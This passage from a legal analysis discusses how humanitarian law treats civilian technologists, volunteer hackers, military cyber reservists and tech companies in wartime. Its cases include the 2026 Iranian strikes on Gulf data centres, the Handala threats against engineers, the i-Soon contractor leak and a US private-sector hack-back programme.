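The best argument against the ICRC's test comes from some of its own experts. They generally agreed that civilian scientists and weapons experts were protected, but some wondered whether this should hold in extreme cases where one person's knowledge could decide a war, such as nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War. An enemy might say the same about a leading AI researcher. The Guidance doesn't adopt this exception, so a researcher would keep her protection under the ICRC's test, but she would be less safe from an enemy that gave more weight to the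 importance of her work.

Adapting a model for a military customer carries more risk. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns companies that an "aggressive adversary" may claim that employees participate directly in hostilities if they refine AI models used to identify military targets or design software for military cyber operations. The ICRC's test wouldn't always support that claim. If an engineer trains a model to recognise missile launchers in satellite images, she is probably still doing research and design. If she adjusts it to find three particular launchers before a planned raid, her work may be an integral part of the raid.

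Of these jobs, support during operations is the most likely to make an employee lose protection, though this again depends on the task. Suppose an engineer on call notices that a model is mistaking lorries for launchers, corrects its settings and produces a new target list an hour before a strike. She is probably participating directly in hostilities. A colleague who restores the model's power supply in that hour has a better claim to protection, because supplying electricity is normally indirect participation. Restarting the model itself after a failure is harder to classify, particularly if the strike can't go ahead without it.

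An employee who refuses to do any of this work doesn't participate in hostilities on the other side, because under the Guidance failing to help an army isn't the same as harming it. But secretly altering the model so that it missed the launchers could be direct participation if she did it to help the enemy.

An engineer might launch an AI agent that keeps breaking into enemy military systems after she goes home. She probably participates when she launches it, but whether she regains her protection that evening may depend on whether she can still control the agent, as with the delayed wiper. An enemy that sees the attack continuing may be unable to tell that she has stopped.

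## Can a volunteer or employee become a lawful combatant?

An engineer who corrects a target list an hour before a strike may lose her protection from attack without gaining a combatant's right to take part in the fighting. The only dependable way to gain that right is to join a belligerent's armed forces.

Combatant status matters most after capture. A captured combatant becomes a prisoner of war, whom the enemy may hold while the fighting lasts but may not punish for lawful acts of war. This immunity doesn't cover war crimes, such as wiping a hospital's servers. A soldier who wipes the servers of an enemy headquarters is immune, but the enemy can try a civilian who does the same for computer crime, even if she fully obeyed humanitarian law.

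Mačák shows that civilians do not commit a war crime merely by taking part in hostilities, since no international criminal tribunal has had a statute that makes this a crime in itself. In The Record's *Should Ukraine rein in its patriotic hackers?*, written in the first year of the full-scale war, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister wrongly said that offensive acts by people without combatant status are war crimes. Civilians do risk prosecution under national law, including Ukraine's own, which prohibited creating malware and interfering with computer systems.

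Combatants gain immunity from prosecution, but the enemy may attack them at any time. Väljataga (2022), in *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine*, thinks that prisoner-of-war status may mean little to a hacker but that immunity could matter a great deal. The exchange can look like a bad bargain for a volunteer who works far from the front, but immunity would matter if, for example, Russian forces later occupied her city.

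### The routes in the Geneva Conventions

Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention lists the people who become prisoners of war if captured, including some who are not combatants.

| Route | Immunity for lawful fighting | Prisoner-of-war status | When the enemy may attack | Technologists who might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Yes | Yes | At any time | Anyone a government formally enrols |
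| Militia that belongs to a state and meets four conditions | Yes | Yes | At any time | Very few hacker groups |
| Civilians accompanying the armed forces | No | Yes | Only while they participate directly | Engineers stationed with a unit |
| Mass rising against an invasion | Yes | Yes | While they take part in the rising | Local people in the first days |
| None of these | No | No | Usually only while they participate directly | Most volunteers and employees |

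National law determines who belongs to a country's regular armed forces. A programmer whom the government formally enrols in them is a combatant even if she never touches a weapon. William Biggerstaff, an American military lawyer, writes in *The Status of Ukraine's "IT Army" Under the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2023) that the members of the IT Army of Ukraine are not enrolled.

Members of a militia outside the regular forces can also be lawful combatants if the militia fights for a belligerent state. The militia must have a commander responsible for its members, wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly and obey the laws of war. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, which binds Ukraine and Russia, defines regular forces and militias together as all organised forces that are under a command responsible to the state and have a disciplinary system that enforces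 the laws of war. Their members must still distinguish themselves from civilians, at least during an attack and the preparations for it.

The IT Army's biggest obstacle to combatant status is its lack of discipline. Biggerstaff found that it seemed to lack both a hierarchy and a commander who could enforce rules. It has since become more professional, and Greipl and colleagues would accept a decentralised command instead of a traditional hierarchy in a group that exists only online. They would count a "digital headquarters", insignia or central recruitment as evidence of organisation. But the group must have clear rules and be able to punish members who break them, and there is some doubt whether criticism or expulsion is enough. An administrator who posts a target on Telegram doesn't know who is attacking it, so he can hardly discipline someone who floods a hospital's servers with traffic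 instead.

A group that officially targets pharmacies and food delivery services is violating the laws of war, however well it disciplines its members.

Article 4A also covers civilians who accompany the armed forces with permission, such as supply contractors and war correspondents. They become prisoners of war if captured, but they remain civilians and have no right to fight. A forward-deployed engineer who lives on an army base with the army's authorisation probably fits this description. A colleague who supports the same army by video call from another country probably doesn't, because she isn't accompanying it. If the engineer on the base ran targeting software during a strike, his captors would have to treat him as a prisoner of war but could still prosecute him for taking part in it.

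### Why a mass rising doesn't fit remote hackers

The last route is the *levée en masse*, a spontaneous uprising by the inhabitants of territory that an invader is approaching but hasn't yet occupied. They need no commander or uniform, but they must have had no time to organise, and they must carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. The idea comes from the revolutionary wars in America and France, and Mačák cites research that found virtually no examples in modern conflicts.

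Thousands of people joined Ukraine's IT Army within days of the February 2022 invasion, but Väljataga thinks the group was too organised and too closely tied to the government to count as a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising of the general population. Its members also shared a particular skill, so they did not represent the general population. She adds that the rule about carrying arms openly makes little sense for hackers, because it would require them not to hide their computers.

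The exception is also meant for people who haven't had time to form regular units, so it could hardly cover an attack on a Russian certification system in the war's fourth year.

A volunteer in Toronto has a weaker claim to combatant status than one in Kharkiv, because no army is approaching her home. The Convention's requirement to be an inhabitant has no exception for cyber operations. Väljataga writes that the requirement does not apply to them, but she doubts that groups with members around the world would qualify.

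The Toronto volunteer's nationality wouldn't stop her from becoming a combatant if she formally joined Ukraine's forces. Russia might not accept this. In 2022, its defence ministry said it would not treat members of Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, as combatants. Her own government might also object. That spring, Denmark and Canada condoned their citizens fighting for Ukraine, while Japan said that fighting in a foreign war remained a crime. The government statements that Väljataga reviewed did not address helping Ukraine by hacking.

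### Estonia's volunteers and Ukraine's planned reserve

Estonia organised its cyber volunteers in peacetime. After cyberattacks in 2007, it created the Cyber Defence League, a unit of the Estonian Defence League, which is a volunteer military organisation under the defence ministry. Specialists from private companies train in the unit in their spare time and can help civilian institutions during a crisis. They already have commanders and rules, and those called into Estonia's wartime forces would be combatants.

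The unit exists mainly to protect Estonian systems, so it is a better model for organising defenders than for organising people who want to attack a foreign country. Membership may even restrict people who want to do that. Väljataga points out that members of voluntary defence organisations have less freedom than other citizens to support a foreign state at war, because their help might appear to come from their own government.

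Ukraine's plans include offensive work. Bill 12349 would create Cyber Forces within the armed forces, with a reserve of outside specialists. The IT Ukraine Association's *First step towards creating Cyber Forces* includes technology company staff among those who could join. The bill reached parliament in December 2024 and passed its first reading on 9 October 2025 with 255 votes. A committee recommended final adoption in June 2026, but BlackSeaNews (2026) reported later that month that parliament still hadn't voted on it. On 10 November 2026 Viktor Taran, a Ukrainian serviceman, complained in the magazine *Focus* that the bill was still stalled.

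Taran argues that Ukraine's cyber units have been fighting since February 2022 without a proper legal basis. But soldiers in those units are already combatants under humanitarian law because they belong to the armed forces. The delay in providing that basis matters more for the civilians who would join the reserve.

Sources differ on the status of those reservists. When the bill passed its first reading, NV's *Ukraine moves to form Cyber Forces within Armed Forces* (2025) reported that they would not have to take military status, and Ukrinform's *Parliament approves creation of Ukraine’s military Cyber Forces* described them as a "civilian component". dev.ua's *The future Cyberforces will recruit IT professionals at the Senior/Lead level* later quoted two people who seemed to disagree. An official at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said reservists would have the status and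 rights of military personnel. Oleksandr Fedienko, a member of parliament, said reservists who were not military personnel would be protected as combatants.

The disagreement could decide whether a captured reservist goes on trial. A state can choose whom to enrol in its armed forces, but it can't give combatant immunity to people it leaves outside them. If the reservists remained civilians, Russia could refuse to treat them as combatants, whatever Ukrainian law called them, unless they qualified in another way.

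The text prepared for the second reading refers to a military reserve, which suggests formal enrolment. According to SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026), the reserve would be open to Ukrainians, foreigners and stateless people who passed a selection process. They could work in peacetime and war, and from anywhere in the world if their commanders ordered it. The bill also offers servicemen and employees of the Cyber Forces up to 1,331,200 hryvnias for taking part in a successful strategic operation. Mercenaries have no right to combatant status. Such payments would not make an enrolled foreigner a mercenary, however, because the definition in Additional Protocol I excludes members of a belligerent's armed forces.

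Working from anywhere appeals to programmers but creates legal problems. Biggerstaff, writing about an earlier plan to enrol the IT Army, warned that combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians, for example by wearing a uniform, or they may lose prisoner-of-war status. Ukraine must also avoid, as far as feasible, putting military objectives in densely populated areas, which is difficult if reservists hack from their flats. A reservist who attacked Russia from a neutral country could create a legal problem for that country too.

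Biggerstaff still thinks the benefits of enrolment far outweigh the risks. This is convincing for someone who regularly breaks into Russian military systems, since she already risks both attack and prosecution. It is less convincing for someone who joins a traffic flood twice a year, because enrolment would expose her to attack for much longer and give her immunity she may never need. That immunity would also not cover anything she did as a civilian before enrolling.

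### Detachment 201

The US Army's Detachment 201, the reserve unit for executives from companies such as Palantir and OpenAI, has a simpler legal basis because its members are commissioned officers. In a war, an officer on duty is a combatant whether she hacks or gives advice.

Reservists' status between periods of duty is less clear. Under the ICRC's 2009 Guidance, reservists who leave active duty and return to civilian life regain civilian protection. That would probably cover an executive who has returned to her company job, although an enemy might argue that an officer who keeps advising the Army has never left active duty. Ukraine's reservists could face the same problem if commanders called them up for one operation at a time. An executive's commission doesn't change the status of anyone else at the company, but colleagues near her could die in an attack aimed at her.

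Most criticism of Detachment 201 has concerned financial conflicts of interest. Palantir already sold software to the Army, and OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million within days of the first officers being sworn in. Critics objected that executives could learn what the Army wanted to buy or steer it towards their own products. The Army replied that the officers would not work on projects that could financially benefit them or their companies, and could not share information with their employers.

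These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as an executive helping to choose between her own company and a competitor. They work less well for general advice. An officer who persuades the Army to use more AI helps every company that sells it, including her own, even if she never discusses a contract.

### What states owe the civilians they involve

A government that leaves its hackers as civilians still has duties towards them. Some lawyers argue that using civilians to fight is itself unlawful because it undermines the principle of distinction. Mačák sympathises with this view but has trouble finding a rule that supports it. The relevant article of Additional Protocol I requires states to distinguish between civilians and combatants, which is narrower than a duty to keep civilians out of the fighting.

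Mačák relies on more specific rules instead. States must take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, and must do what they feasibly can to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of those operations. Encouraging people to do something that will make them lose their protection is hard to reconcile with either duty. One objection is that these rules no longer cover civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. Mačák replies that the rules still covered them when the government was urging them to join in.

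This is a good reply when a government recruits its own residents, but it is weaker for volunteers abroad, because a Canadian in Toronto, for example, is not under Ukraine's control.

Human rights law may also limit what a government can ask people to do. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for exposing someone to ill-treatment by another state, for instance by extraditing them. Mačák applies the same reasoning to the right to life. A government would probably violate that right if it asked people near the front to send targeting information from their phones without warning them that they could become targets. He doesn't think all encouragement is unlawful. He compares less dangerous work to volunteer firefighting, which a state may request if it explains the risks and takes reasonable steps to reduce them.

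Conscription complicates this argument because a state may force people into its army and expose them to far greater danger. Mačák answers that conscripts become combatants and gain immunity and prisoner-of-war status, whereas a civilian hacker takes on some of a soldier's risks without either benefit.

The rules on children are stricter. Under Additional Protocol I, states must do everything feasible to keep children under 15 from taking a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC recommends a limit of 18. Keeping children out is difficult when anyone can download attack software, and children may see using it as another game. Greipl and colleagues suggest restricting children's access to such tools and having apps for reporting military information warn users of the risks when they download, install and use them.

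### The Red Cross's rules for hackers

In October 2023 two ICRC advisers, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published eight rules for civilian hackers. They restate existing law in simple language:

1. Do not direct cyberattacks against civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
3. When attacking a military objective, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
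4. Do not target medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack anything that the population needs to survive or that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam.
6. Do not threaten violence to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not incite others to break humanitarian law.
8. Obey the rules even if the enemy doesn't.

They also listed four obligations for states. A state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It must not encourage anyone to break humanitarian law, must try to prevent violations by hackers on its territory, and must prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations.

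The last rule for hackers addresses an argument that was already common in Ukraine. Natalia Tkachuk, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, had told The Record that attacking Russian propaganda television technically broke international law, but asked why Ukraine couldn't hit back when Russia was bombing its civilian infrastructure. Sean Townsend, spokesman for the hacktivist group Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, had promised to hack both military and civilian infrastructure in Russia.

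Hacker groups gave the BBC mixed answers about the new rules. Killnet's leader first asked why he should listen to the Red Cross, but within days his group said it would comply. The IT Army said it would do its best to follow the rules even if this put it at a disadvantage. Anonymous Sudan, another hacktivist group, called the rules unworkable.

Hackers risk little by making promises like these, because the ICRC cannot punish them for breaking the rules. The IT Army's attack on Russia's Mercury food-certification system in October 2025 is hard to reconcile with the rule against attacking civilian objects.

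## What did the 2026 war with Iran show about attacks on technology companies?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Spies and hackers had often attacked commercial data centres before, but *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on them in a military operation.

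### Which strikes are confirmed

Amazon confirmed the two direct hits in the Emirates. Its data centre in Bahrain was also damaged that day, apparently because a drone hit something nearby. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes a claim by Iran's Fars news agency that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. It isn't clear whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at another target.

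Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and is far enough from the others that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this prevented the standard recovery plan from working, because the plan relies on another zone in the same region. Banks, payment companies and the taxi and delivery app Careem had outages.

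Data centres in Iran came under attack too. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. On 11 March a missile hit another, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, citing *The Jerusalem Post*, says US or Israeli forces apparently fired it.

At about the same time, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of around 30 sites linked to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, calling them "enemy technology infrastructure". On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, made a broader threat, accusing US technology and AI companies of helping to choose and track people for assassination and naming 18 companies as targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026)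 lists them: the hardware makers Apple, Cisco, Dell, HP, Intel and Nvidia; the software and internet companies Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir; and Boeing, GE, JP Morgan, Tesla, G42 and Spire Solutions.

Two of these 18 companies, the AI company G42 and the cybersecurity company Spire Solutions, are based in the Emirates, though news reports often called all 18 American. The Guards told employees of all 18 to leave their workplaces immediately and told people living within a kilometre to evacuate. They said they would target one company facility "for every assassination in Iran", starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April.

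Amazon was not on the list, but its Bahrain site was reportedly hit again on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's facility but did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the *Financial Times* that the facility was Amazon's (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

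The evidence for a strike on Oracle is much weaker. On 2 April Iranian media claimed that the Guards had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the Dubai government dismissed this as fake news, according to NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes*. Two days later, debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the front of an Oracle building in the city. The authorities called it a minor incident, according to Gulf Today's *Dubai says no injuries from debris falling on Oracle building facade* (2026).

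In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had already restarted their systems elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

### What happened to staff

There appear to be no confirmed reports that the strikes killed or injured technology workers at their companies' buildings, although Bahrain's ministry did not say whether the fire on 1 April hurt anyone. Even so, staff were in danger, and many companies seem to have been unprepared.

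More than 1,000 people were in Dubai for a Google sales event that ended hours before the war began. When airports closed, many were stuck in hotels, some with their families. Google got many of its staff out within a week. To Vima's *Google's rush to get 1000 of its people out of Dubai*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that several people the newspaper had contacted just before the war said their employers had told them nothing about the risks or any emergency plans.

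Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai office and had employees work remotely, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war*. Several Indian IT companies told staff in the region to stay indoors. One of them, Tata Consultancy Services, suspended all travel to and from the region for its roughly 9,000 employees across West Asia and Africa, according to Outlook Business' *TCS, Infosys, Others Scramble to Protect Staff in Gulf Countries*.

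Threats disrupted work even at sites that were not hit. HR Brew (2026) reported that on 11 March, as Iranian media named US banks and technology companies as targets, Citi told staff to leave its Dubai offices and HSBC did the same in Qatar. After the Guards published their list, Intel said it was taking steps to protect its workers and buildings in the region. Microsoft, Google and JP Morgan did not give Quartz a statement.

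Amazon said that recovery from the damage required "careful assessment to ensure the safety of our operators", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*, describes an internal memo in which Amazon told its teams to cut their own services in both regions to the minimum to free capacity for customers moving their data out.

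### Threats against named engineers

On 26 March a hacking group called Handala published the names, passport details and home addresses of 28 people it described as senior American engineers working on military projects in Israel. They worked for Lockheed Martin, the US weapons manufacturer. Handala said it had phoned some of them and recited their children's names and their weekend habits. It told all 28 to leave Israel within 48 hours or their homes would become "missile targets", and it threatened relatives in the United States.

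The leak seems at least partly genuine. Hollingworth found in *Lockheed Martin responds to Iran-linked hackers’ 48-hour ultimatum to staff* that the passport scans looked real and matched the LinkedIn profiles of senior staff, although some addresses were out of date and some people had already left the region. Lockheed Martin said only that it knew of the claims and was confident in its security.

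Handala presents itself as an independent group of activists, but the US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry controls it. On 19 March the department announced it had seized four of the ministry's web domains, including two that Handala had used to publish personal data. The seizure did little to stop the group, which published the Lockheed Martin leak on its other sites a week later. Handala had begun targeting engineers before the war, when it offered $30,000 bounties on people it said had worked on Israeli drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran-linked hackers claim to expose alleged Israeli drone engineers, offer $30,000 bounties*.

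A hacking group without missiles can still physically threaten engineers if it has their addresses. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) concludes that the ministry has probably extended the Handala name to online networks that offer people money for arson, assassination and spying. On 26 April one of these networks claimed to have burned the car of an Israeli security officer. Handala announced a temporary pause after a ceasefire in early April, but by 28 April it was claiming to have published personal details of US forces in the Middle East.

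### When a data centre is a lawful target

Iran's attacks on the Emirates and Bahrain started an armed conflict with each country, so humanitarian law applied to the strikes. Under that law, every object that isn't a military objective is a civilian object, and an enemy may not attack it. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I gives the definition. It binds Iran, Israel and the United States only as customary law. A building is a military objective only if it meets both parts:

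1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A commercial data centre becomes a military objective mainly through its "use", what an army does with it now, or its "purpose", what an army will do with it later. Schmitt and Klonowska, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, stress that a contract between a company and a military is not enough. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but this doesn't make every building they own a military objective. The particular building has to serve the military or be almost certain to do so in the future.

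A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems clearly contributes to military action, but one that only stores personnel files for park rangers does not, even though the rangers work for a government.

Schmitt and Klonowska think the first part of the definition is fairly easy to meet and the second usually matters more. If an army trained an AI model in a data centre before the war and no longer uses the building, destroying it offers no definite advantage. But if an army keeps copies of its files in three data centres, they argue, destroying one still offers a definite advantage, though a small one. This seems generous to the attacker when the army can switch to another copy at once, because the advantage is supposed to be concrete and perceptible.

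There is no public evidence that any military used the Amazon buildings that Iran hit. US rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on US military premises unless an official authorises an exception. The buildings could more plausibly have run military AI systems than stored military data, because fast-moving operations need computers nearby, but this is also speculation. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

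*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces were using the data centres it hit. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, send a message to supporters of the US military and disrupt daily life. Georgia Tech adds the simpler possibility that Iran hit the data centres because it could. They are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and some also hit hotels and airports.

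None of these motives would make a data centre a military objective. An attacker has to establish what a building is used for before striking it. According to Schmitt and Klonowska, an attacker may not strike a building to find out. If Fars described Iran's reason correctly, the attack was unlawful, and evidence found afterwards could not justify it.

Most lawyers hold that an attacker who is in doubt about an object must presume it is civilian. The attacker doesn't need complete certainty, and how much doubt is acceptable depends partly on the target's value and on how much civilian harm a mistake would cause. Cloud companies make this assessment unusually difficult because they don't publish which customers use which buildings, and a customer's work can move between countries in moments. This secrecy should legally protect data centres, since an enemy that can't tell what a building does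 should leave it alone, but it may encourage the enemy to guess instead.

Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian strikes probable war crimes, while Schmitt and Klonowska say there is too little public information for a definite judgement. Moffet and Travers also argue that bombing a data centre could be indiscriminate even if an army used part of it, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. This goes further than the usual view, which is that the whole building becomes a military objective once an army's use of part of it meets the definition of one. That view leaves open how much weight the attacker must give to everything else in the building.

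The same tests apply to the strikes on Tehran. Bank Sepah's state ownership doesn't determine whether its data centre was a lawful target. SMEX, a digital rights group in the region, reported that one of the Tehran sites had links to the Revolutionary Guards, but the legality of striking it depends on what the Guards did there.

### The civilian servers in the same building

Suppose an army rents one of ten server halls in a data centre and uses it to plan air strikes. The other nine halls serve shops, a bank and a hospital. The building is a dual-use object and probably a military objective, but an attack must satisfy two more rules. The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The precautions rule requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce that harm.

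The United States and Israel don't count the nine civilian halls as civilian harm, because they treat a building that can't be attacked in parts as a single military objective. The ICRC does count them. The table follows Schmitt and Klonowska's account of the two positions.

| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to civilian servers in the building | Doesn't count | Counts |
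| Deaths and injuries among civilians in the building | Count | Count |
| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Patients harmed because a hospital's systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Customers unable to use a banking app for a day | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The ICRC's position would also affect how the enemy attacks. If hackers could cut the army off from its hall without damaging the others, the enemy would have to consider that option before sending a drone. If the enemy could destroy the army's hall alone, it would have to limit the attack to that hall. On the American and Israeli view, the need to spare civilian servers would not by itself require either precaution.

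The ICRC's view seems fairer to the other customers, who usually don't know that they share a building with an army. But applying it requires information that attackers often lack. Attackers have to consider only harm they can foresee, and a cloud company's security makes it hard to find out that a hospital depends on a particular building.

Lost data raises a further problem because lawyers disagree about whether data is an object. If it isn't, destroying a company's only copy of its records may not count as civilian damage, even though losing the records might hurt the company more than losing the servers. Amazon's September announcement shows that such losses can be permanent.

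Governments that use commercial data centres must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of enemy attacks. South Korea built a separate data centre for its military, so civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked it in 2017. Amazon makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon that can operate away from civilian servers. If an army has to share a building, it can at least avoid one that supports hospitals or banks.

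Moffet and Travers would require physical separation of military and civilian computing, comparing a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires this. Israel argues that commercial clouds provide advanced processors and storage that state data centres alone can't match, which may explain why it uses them but not why military work has to share a building with civilian data such as hospital records.

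### People inside a lawful target

A technician who replaces failed disks in the army's hall is normally a civilian who isn't taking a direct part in hostilities. The enemy must not target her, but it may target the building if it is a military objective. Her death would not make the attack unlawful unless the total expected civilian harm was excessive. The attacker must count her when estimating that harm under both views of dual-use buildings. It may also have to attack at night if fewer people would be there and waiting wouldn't lose the military advantage.

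A civilian technology employee's legal protection from attack matters most when she leaves work. Even when the law allows an enemy to bomb the data centre where she works, it forbids following her home to kill her. UNIDIR expects armies to need more civilian engineers in or near the front lines to maintain military systems, which would expose the engineers to attacks on nearby soldiers and equipment.

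The Guards' warning to employees doesn't change this. Attackers generally have to give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. But a warning can't turn an ordinary office into a military objective, and an employee who ignores it and goes to work is still a civilian.

Naming a company doesn't make its staff or buildings lawful targets. Humanitarian law has no category for an enemy company, so an attacker has to assess each building and each person separately. The Guards' list included a bank, a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer as well as software companies. They also proposed to attack one facility for each assassination, but an assassination in Tehran doesn't change how a Tesla office in Dubai is used.

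Some people at these companies, such as an engineer operating Palantir's targeting software during a strike, might still temporarily lose their legal protection from attack. The engineers on Handala's list probably kept theirs if they designed or maintained weapons in general. Publishing their addresses made them easier to find but didn't make their homes lawful targets.

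## What happens when governments hire companies to hack?

The United States says that Iran's intelligence ministry uses the name Handala to hide its own role. China's security agencies instead often hire private companies to hack for them. In February 2024, someone posted hundreds of contracts, sales documents and staff chats from one of those companies, i-Soon, on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

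### Inside a Chinese contractor

Many of i-Soon's customers were provincial and city police bureaus in China. The company also sold to the state security ministry and the armed forces. Its staff broke into the networks of foreign governments and telephone companies, built tools for taking over phones and email accounts, and prepared bids for new contracts.

US prosecutors say that i-Soon could earn tens of thousands of dollars from hacking a single email inbox, but its employees complained in the chats about low wages.

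Buying from companies this way gives a government more hackers than it employs and lets it deny involvement. But it also gives the companies a reason to break into systems that no official has chosen, as i-Soon allegedly did. A police bureau that buys the stolen files afterwards never had to decide whether the break-in was worth the risk of a dispute with another country. Two recent American plans are attempts to get the extra hackers while leaving that decision with the government.

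### The US programme against criminal groups

US law lets companies defend their own networks but has long barred them from hacking back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes a long debate about whether the ban leaves companies with too few ways to protect themselves. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain* notes that the government promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum meant to fulfill that promise.

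The memorandum creates a programme in which vetted US companies carry out surveillance and effects operations against foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. It doesn't let companies hack back on their own. The main argument for the programme is the scale of the crime. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

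Suppose a bank traces a wave of fraud to a group abroad. It shares what it knows with a company in the programme under a commercial agreement. The company proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, the federal body in charge. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, consult each other and check that the plan won't interfere with another agency's work. The company may act only after the directors give it written approval and instructions.

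If the company's staff find they have gone beyond what the directors approved, for example by entering a computer in the United States, they must stop and tell the centre immediately. The departments may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The White House memorandum calls these "Critical Outcomes" and doesn't say whether a more senior official could approve such an operation. The limit still allows a lot of damage, because the definition of an effects operation includes destroying data and equipment.

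The programme depends on existing law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises a panel at which Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said that a president's memorandum can't override the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That law already exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement agencies, and the memorandum describes the programme in almost the same words. A company is therefore protected under American law only while it does the government's work as instructed.

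### When is a hacking group part of a government?

The programme is meant to be used against criminals, not governments' own hackers. But under the memorandum's distinction between the two, many hackers who work for governments count as criminals.

A foreign group is a permitted target if it commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests, and is neither an "institutional part" of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under the direction of one. Officials must assume a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

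i-Soon is a private company that allegedly did some of its hacking on its own initiative. If so, it was not "wholly" operated under the Chinese government's direction, so a company like it could be a permitted target even if US officials knew who its customers were.

Suppose a foreign contractor of this kind steals designs from American manufacturers. A US company proposes wiping one of the contractor's servers, the directors approve, and an engineer in Virginia does it. The contractor was also using that server to spy on a neighbouring country for its own government. The engineer followed her instructions exactly, but to the contractor's government, an American under US government control has destroyed part of a state intelligence operation.

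The presumption of independence can also cause this. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn looked like a group of volunteers until Mandiant linked it to Russian military intelligence in 2024. If officials only suspected such a link, they would have to assume under the memorandum that the group was independent. An intelligence service that hides its role well would therefore make its hackers easier to approve as targets. The presumption works against a group whose status is in doubt, although humanitarian law protects a person from attack when it is unclear whether they are a civilian.

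Officials can still refuse a target that a company proposes. The programme's procedures must include a way to keep operations aimed at criminal groups and to take account of other US interests, and the State Department and the intelligence agencies take part in the process for avoiding clashes. Jason Kikta of the software company Automox, another member of the panel, called it "just farcical" to think that private companies are better than the National Security Agency (NSA) at working out who is behind an attack. This is a good reason not to let companies choose targets alone, but a weaker objection to a programme in which they only propose them, provided that the officials who decide consult the NSA.

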